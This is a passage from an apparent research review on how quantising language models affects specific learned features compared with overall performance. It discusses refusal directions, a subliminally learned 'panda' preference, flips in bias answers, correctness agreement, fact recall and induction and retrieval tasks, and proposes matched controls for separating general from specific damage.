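| 16 bits | 53.1%, 55.8% | 50.8%, 51.2% |
| HQQ, 8 bits | 56.5%, 56.9% | 51.6%, 52.1% |
| HQQ, 4 bits | 60.9%, 66.9% | 50.0%, 51.6% |
| NF4 | 27.9%, 29.5% | 53.0%, 51.3% |

The controls stayed between 16.9% and 18.1%. The students trained on panda text started equally close to 50% and barely moved, so closeness to a decision boundary can't be the whole explanation. However, their training took 9 steps instead of 342 and changed the weights by a different amount. Masud and Shefa acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these differences from that of subliminal learning itself.

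As in Kaya's study, the arrangement of the errors matters more than their size. Shuffling HQQ's errors within groups of 64 weights gave probabilities from 25% to 77% in the students trained on numbers. Across four shuffles, these students' average lead over the controls was 0.88 times its 16-bit value, so random arrangements have little effect on average, though a single one can have a large effect.

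Masud and Shefa took the mean difference between a student's activations and the base model's at layer 14, then tracked this direction under 4-bit HQQ and under random noise of the same size, a different pair of conditions from those in the table. In both conditions, the direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the original and kept over 93% of its strength. But HQQ raised the probability of "panda" by up to 16 points, while the noise lowered it by 1 to 22 points.

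For NF4, the only check was how much of the weight change from fine-tuning survived quantisation, and the result was 99.4%. This figure can stay near 100% even if the rounding errors are much larger than the weight change itself. It is calculated by projecting the rounded weight change onto the original one, and rounding errors unrelated to the original change mostly cancel in a sum over billions of weights.

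Masud and Shefa measured the direction on 200 prompts about numbers and the preference on 50 questions about animals, so the signal could survive on the number prompts and weaken on the animal questions. They also did not train a probe or intervene on the direction, so the direction may not cause the model to answer "panda".

### Rounding only the output layer

One of Masud and Shefa's tests avoids most of these problems. They rounded only the output layer, which produces the word scores, to 3 bits and left the rest of the model at 16 bits. All activations before that layer are therefore identical to the original model's, so any probe trained on them has the same accuracy.

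The students' probability of answering "panda" fell to 41% and 42%, while the controls stayed at 17%, so the students lost about a third of their lead over the controls. Probabilities can exaggerate such a change, but the loss is still about 30% when the averages are converted to log-odds. In the toy model, this would correspond to the gain falling from 1.0 to 0.7 with no change in the activations.

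This is the closest any of these studies comes to a dissociation, but it isn't a complete demonstration, because the students' activations differ from the controls' in more than one feature and the researchers did not remove the preference to measure its effect. Rounding the output layer doesn't always weaken the preference. At 4 bits, applying HQQ to the whole model gave probabilities 4 to 5 points higher than applying it to everything except the output layer. Rounding the output layer also can't explain the NF4 result, because those models kept that layer at 16 bits.

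### The cases compared

| Case | Decoding | Direction | Behaviour | Intervention on the feature | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Chhabra and Khalili | Not measured | Cosine of 0.990 to 0.996 | No rates for quantised models | Still changes refusals; size not compared | No sign of lost use |
| Refusal, Kadadekar | Not measured | Cosine above 0.97; length not measured | Refusals fell by 12 to 68 points | None | Unclear: software, a common shift, or causes outside the direction |
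| Refusal, Kaya | Not measured | Movement along it does not predict behaviour | Small shifts in opposite directions | None; only weight errors varied | A shift near the decision boundary |
| Truth, Fu and colleagues | Near 100% at 16 and 4 bits | Groups less separated at 4 bits | False answers on instruction at every precision | None | The original has the same gap |
| Panda preference, Masud and Shefa, 4 bits | Not measured | Cosine of about 0.9 with HQQ or noise | HQQ raised it; noise lowered it | None; only weight errors varied | The direction may not be the whole cause |
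| Panda preference, Masud and Shefa, output layer at 3 bits | Unchanged, because the activations are identical | Unchanged | About a third of the lead lost | None | A changed output layer; closest to a dissociation |

Kadadekar's cases most need an intervention, because the falls are large and their cause is unsettled. A fair test would run the original and quantised models in the same software and measure how much the refusal direction contributes to the margin in each. An unchanged contribution would point to a shift or another cause, as Zhou and colleagues' patching results do for facts lost at 4 bits. If the contribution fell but a retrained probe still separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, and by the same distance, the quantised models would be using the feature less.

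## How feature loss relates to general performance loss

Rounding disturbs every weight in a model, so a feature may lose influence only because the whole model has become worse. The rival to this general-loss view is that quantisation weakens some features' influence by more than the model's overall decline can explain. Finding that a feature stays decodable but loses influence does not show which view is right, because causal use could fall for every feature at once while all of them stay decodable.

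### What each view predicts

| | General loss | Specific loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features | Lose about the same share of their effect as the feature in question | Keep much more of their effect |
| Perplexity | Rises as the feature loses its effect | May hardly change |
| Tasks | All suffer, some much more than others | Tasks that need the feature suffer more than equally fragile tasks that don't |

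A general loss of performance can lower accuracy more on some tasks than on others, so uneven losses are easy to misread as damage to specific abilities. Suppose quantisation lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%. Accuracy falls by 4 points on a one-step task, but from about 90% to 60% on a task that needs ten correct steps, even though every step is affected equally.

Perplexity is also a weak test, because it averages over all tokens. If a feature matters for one token in a thousand, and losing it raises that token's negative log-probability by 3, perplexity rises by only 0.3%. A model can therefore lose specific features or behaviours while its average scores stay stable. Duan found failing SAE features at almost unchanged perplexity, and Kadadekar found fewer refusals at stable answer quality. But neither measured how much influence unrelated features had lost,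 which is where the two views differ most clearly.

### How averages hide change

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantisation, it gets 80 of those wrong and 80 of the others right. Its accuracy is still 70%, but 160 answers have changed between right and wrong. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, recommends counting losses ("hurts") separately from gains ("helps"). It also uses a flip rate, which here means the share of questions on which the quantised model gives a different answer from the original, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

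Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantised versions on 13 tests of social bias. The study appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Even where the total bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers on two multiple-choice tests flipped between biased and unbiased, as did 21% on a test of longer conversations. The 21% is less certain because a language model labelled those replies, and on some of the tests only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real.

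Overall, answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip when the model was uncertain. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (all options equally likely). Answers with an entropy above 0.66 flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while those below 0.33 flipped less than 2% of the time on most tests.

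General noise would produce the same pattern, since it mostly reverses decisions with small margins, in both directions. The flips therefore show that answers can change without the average revealing it, but they aren't evidence that any particular feature has lost its influence. Hua and colleagues also found that more answers flipped when they trained models to be less certain before quantising them, though they acknowledge that this training may have changed more than the models' certainty.

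Bit-width mattered too. About 2% of the total bias scores changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

Totals can also hide opposite changes for different groups of people. Across the quantised versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers became 10.3% less common for short people and 7% more common for men. The larger changes in the study's abstract, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from two different models, and the most extreme results among many groups will partly reflect chance.

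### Correctness agreement

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the quantised model answer correctly. If $A_0$ and $A_q$ are the two models' accuracies, the agreement must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ A_0 + A_q - 1) \le \mathrm{CA} \le \min(A_0, A_q)$$

If the original and quantised models each get 60% of questions right, the share they both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the quantised model still gets the same questions right.

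One study tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in llama.cpp formats from 8 bits down to 2. The highest agreement, measured as the share of questions that both the original and the quantised model got right, was 68.2%, for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. The study concludes that the other 31.8% of decisions flipped, but this includes questions that both models got wrong. The original got 80.8% right and the 6-bit version 71.0%. Quantisation changed 12.6% of the answers from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, a total of 15.4%.

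Even those changes may have little to do with rounding. The ARC accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B drops from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits and is still 62.0% in the 4-bit K format. Its correctness agreement is 57.3% at both bit-widths. Vicuna-7B gains more than 10 points at 8 bits. If rounding caused these differences, they should grow as precision falls. Rababah and colleagues may have run the original models with different software or prompts. If so, it would be safer to compare the 8-bit and 4-bit versions with each other.

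On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, Vicuna-7B scored 52% both before and after 6-bit quantisation, with an agreement of only 29.4%. Chance is 50% on this test, so the model was practically guessing both times. Two independent guessers with 52% accuracy would agree on a right answer 27% of the time, so the low agreement doesn't show that the model lost an ability.

### Which weights are most sensitive

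Rababah and colleagues conclude that the query and key matrices are the most sensitive to quantisation, but Zhou and colleagues found the value matrices and the MLPs' output matrices more sensitive in Llama and Mistral.

Rababah and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in each matrix before and after rounding, using statistics such as skewness, kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and KL divergence. Zhou and colleagues instead rounded one type of matrix at a time and counted how many facts the model could still recall. The recall test is much better evidence of what the model needs, because rounding can change the shape of a weight distribution without changing the model's answers.

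For the query and key weights, the KL divergence exceeds 5 at 3 bits but is only about 0.75 at 2 bits, even though 2-bit rounding is coarser.

Mixed precision may explain part of the result. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured the actual bits per weight of files in llama.cpp's formats and found that one labelled as 2-bit averaged 2.79. The file stored MLP weights at about 2.1 bits and attention weights at about 3.6. If a format similarly gives value matrices more bits than query and key matrices, the queries and keys will change more just because the format rounds them more coarsely.

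### Inputs and facts that fail first

General performance loss can be very uneven across inputs. Chang and colleagues found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods do the most harm on the same web documents. Across 50 pairs of methods, the average correlation between errors was 0.82. The length of the residual stream vectors in the full-precision model helped predict which documents would have large errors, and the model relied on precise late-layer activations when processing those documents. Much of the vulnerability thus comes from the input and the original model.

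*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, by Anish Sathyanarayanan and Min Xu, reports a similar pattern for facts. Because they studied activation quantisation, their results apply to weight quantisation only by analogy. In most experiments they left the weights at 16 bits and rounded the inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits.

With the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on trivia questions the model had to answer from memory fell by 10% to 23%. But in 33 of 34 pairs of settings, the one with the larger rise in perplexity also had the larger drop in accuracy.

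The researchers estimated how widely known a fact is by checking how many of three other models could answer the question. The quantised models lost 43% to 51% of the answers that none of the three knew, but 6% to 9% of those that all three knew, or 19% in the weakest model. The odds of losing an answer roughly halved with each additional model that knew it, even among answers that the original model gave with similar confidence.

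Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random errors to test whether the rounding error itself was the cause. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 777 questions correctly at full precision.

| Error in the activations | Perplexity | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 8.84 | 227 |
| Errors of the same sizes with random signs | Not reported | 242 |
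| Gaussian noise of the same total power | 8.94 | 506 |

Random signs did about as much damage as real rounding, and Gaussian noise also removed mostly lesser-known facts. These facts are therefore fragile under any disturbance, as the general-loss view predicts.

With Gaussian noise, perplexity is almost the same as with real rounding, but the model loses more than twice as many answers. Matching a control to real rounding on perplexity therefore does not guarantee equal damage, and neither does matching total noise power if the noise is spread differently over the coordinates.

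### Induction and retrieval

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also used tasks made of random tokens, which a model can't solve from its general knowledge of language. In the induction task, a token appears for a second time and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. The prompt in the retrieval task lists pairs of tokens, and the model has to recall the partner of one token.

They first rounded the residual stream at a single layer. The table shows the median share of original accuracy that the models kept, taken over model families and layers.

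| Change to the residual stream | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 68.1% | 27.2% |
| 3-bit rounding | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian noise as large as the 3-bit error | 68.1% | 21.9% |
| The 3-bit error with random signs | 69.5% | 18.8% |
| 3-bit rounding after rotation | 98.0% | 69.4% |

Quantisation harms retrieval more than induction, but so does random noise, so this difference isn't evidence that quantisation damages retrieval specifically. Retrieval accuracy was also lower at full precision, at 27% to 46% compared with at least 95% for induction.

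The 3-bit result rules out the simplest general-loss view, in which only the size of the error matters. Real rounding eliminates induction, while noise of the same size leaves two-thirds of it. When a few coordinates are very large, real rounding sets most of the others to zero, which deletes part of the signal. Rotation before rounding spreads the large values over all coordinates and prevents most of the damage. When the researchers rotated the inputs of every linear layer and rounded them to 4 bits, noise of the same size did 81% to 121% as much damage to induction as the real rounding error.

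The researchers then used patching to find which components the damage passes through in three models. In each model, which had between 448 and 1,152 attention heads, they copied the outputs of the 30 heads most important for retrieval from the full-precision version into the quantised one. This closed 59% to 74% of the gap between the two versions in the log-probability of the right answer. When they tested the top 12 heads individually, at most two mattered for retrieval, compared with 7 to 11 for induction.

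Retrieval damage seems to come from slight disturbances in many heads rather than one broken connection. In two of the models, random noise did much of its damage through the same heads as rounding. In the third, restoring those heads did not help against noise, though the estimate was very uncertain. A disturbance that affects the whole model can therefore reduce performance on a task mainly through the components that perform it, so finding the damage in particular heads does not show that it is specific to that task.

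A smaller experiment in the same study quantised only the weights, using GPTQ to round them to 4 bits and leaving the activations at 16 bits.

| Model | Perplexity | Induction accuracy | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 to 8.11 | 0.971 to 0.967 | 0.495 to 0.472 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 to 9.68 | 0.978 to 0.977 | 0.442 to 0.493 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.90 to 8.09 | 0.978 to 0.977 | 0.510 to 0.464 |
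| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 to 8.94 | 0.983 to 0.980 | 0.380 to 0.359 |

Induction barely changed. Retrieval fell in three models and rose in the fourth, and the researchers can't explain the rise. With 4-bit AWQ weights, retrieval in Qwen3-8B fell by a fifth, from 0.480 to 0.383, while perplexity rose by about 6%. The researchers did not test the effect of adding noise of matching size to the weights, so it isn't clear whether any weight error of that size would have had the same effect.

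### Whether rarely reinforced behaviours fail first

Ferrara offers a reason why quantisation would damage some behaviours before others, even though it disturbs all the weights. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each bit removed roughly doubles the rounding error, and this error has nothing to do with any particular behaviour.
2. The error shifts the margin between two possible replies by a random amount, which averages zero and has a standard deviation $\sigma$ that also doubles with each bit removed.
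3. A reply with margin $m$ therefore changes with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, the same formula as for reward models in *The Vulnerability Window*.
4. Behaviours that training often reinforces have wide margins, and behaviours that it rarely reinforces have narrow ones.

Rarely reinforced behaviours therefore fail first. Suppose a refusal has a margin of 6, and the choice not to volunteer a stereotype has a margin of 1. If removing one bit raises $\sigma$ from 1 to 2, the refusal changes 0.1% of the time instead of almost never, while the other choice changes 31% of the time instead of 16%.

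The claim about the size of the error holds for round-to-nearest. The claim that the shifts average to zero is less certain, because one fixed set of errors can shift most of a behaviour's margins in the same direction, as Kaya's experiments on refusal suggest.

The argument depends mostly on the link between reinforcement and margins, which Ferrara calls a modelling claim, and Ferrara measures no margins. Ferrara also claims that quantisers fail to protect weights that matter for bias because their calibration texts are mostly code and chat. The evidence given is that open-ended bias gets worse while other abilities hold up, which is what the argument is meant to explain.

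That worsening is uncertain. Qwen3.6-27B's rates of refusing harmful requests and avoiding biased multiple-choice answers hardly changed between 16 bits and about 1 bit. The share of open-ended answers found to contain a stereotype depended on which language model judged them.

| Judge | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet-5 | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |

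Only the judge from the same model family found a steady rise, and its verdicts did not correlate with those of two independent judges on a smaller sample. This test also has no 16-bit result, so we can't tell from the table how common stereotypes were before quantisation. A second benchmark gives better evidence of a rise. As bit width fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, the share of continuations that the independent judge rated as biased rose from 13.5% to 23.0%. The share also rose in the other judge's ratings.

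Duan's SAE results partly test Ferrara's theory that rarely reinforced behaviours leave weak signals in the weights, and that rounding corrupts weak signals most. Duan confirmed that weak features are fragile. However, rare features were no more fragile than common ones once he accounted for activation strength, so rarity alone is a poor guide to what quantisation will damage.

This doesn't refute Ferrara, because how often a feature fires on ordinary text differs from how often training reinforced a behaviour. A refusal feature may rarely fire on web pages even though safety training strengthened it thousands of times. The trivia results also suggest that rarity matters for stored facts, if the facts that few models recall correctly are ones that appear rarely in training data. A proper test would measure the margins of several behaviours at full precision and use them to predict which will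 fail first, before quantising the model.

### Controls for general damage

The most direct way to test whether quantisation has damaged one feature in particular is to compare it with unrelated control features. The researcher chooses these from the same layer before seeing results from the quantised model, and matches them to the target on how strongly they activate and how much they affect the output at full precision. Without this matching, a weak target will seem specifically damaged just because weak features are fragile. The researcher should also measure the effects on margins rather than probabilities.

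Adding random noise to the full-precision weights tests whether the loss comes from the particular arrangement of the rounding errors. The noise keeps the size of each rounding error and changes only its sign or position. The researcher needs several noisy versions, because Masud and Shefa found that a single shuffle could move a learned preference a long way in either direction. If the target feature loses as much influence under random errors as under quantisation, it is fragile in general. It may still be more fragile than other features, so noise can't replace the control features.

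A researcher can test whether another kind of compression does the same harm by pruning the model until its perplexity matches the quantised model's, as Duan did for SAE features, and then repeating the intervention. For causal use, matching perplexity alone is not enough, because Gaussian noise and rounding affected trivia answers differently at nearly equal perplexity. Also matching accuracy on a few unrelated tasks would make the comparison fairer.

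Finally, the model's outputs have to remain coherent before and after the intervention. At 2 bits, where Zhou and colleagues describe the whole computation collapsing, almost any feature would lose its effect. A good check includes easy questions unrelated to the feature.

### An invented example

Suppose that removing a feature from a full-precision model lowers the margin for the right answer by 3.0 on average, but lowers it by only 1.2 in the 4-bit version. The feature's effect has fallen by 60%. Over 20 matched control features, the average fall is 15%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

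If the target had declined only by the same proportion as the controls, its effect would be 0.85 × 3.0 = 2.55. General loss therefore accounts for 0.45 of the total fall of 1.8, and the other 1.35 needs a different explanation.

The strength of this evidence depends on how much the controls' losses vary. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, the target's loss is nine standard deviations from the controls' average, and chance is an implausible explanation. If it is 25 points, the target's loss is 1.8 standard deviations away, and one of the 20 controls could easily have lost as much. The evidence would also be weaker if the researcher had tested many target features and reported the one with the largest loss.

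If the controls vary little, the researcher may conclude that this feature lost more influence than comparable features did. Whether the model has stopped using a signal that is still there, and whether quantisation in particular is responsible, depends on further measurements:

| Further result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A retrained probe finds the two groups of examples as far apart as before | The feature is just as distinct but has less effect, which is a dissociation |
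| The groups are only 40% as far apart, with unchanged noise | The feature itself has weakened, which is enough to explain the loss |
| Random weight errors of the same size also cause losses of 60% and 15% | The feature is unusually fragile, but quantisation is not a special cause |
| Random errors cause a loss of only 15% for both | The arrangement of the rounding errors matters |
| Pruning to the same perplexity and accuracy causes a loss of 15% for both | A general decline of this size does not by itself produce the extra loss |
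| The 4-bit model fails easy, unrelated questions | The experiment supports no conclusion about this feature |

If the probe result suggests a dissociation, the researcher can patch the full-precision activation into the quantised model and remove the feature from that activation. An effect of about 2.55 would suggest that the feature's direction has moved, while an effect still near 1.2 would suggest that the later layers respond less to the feature.
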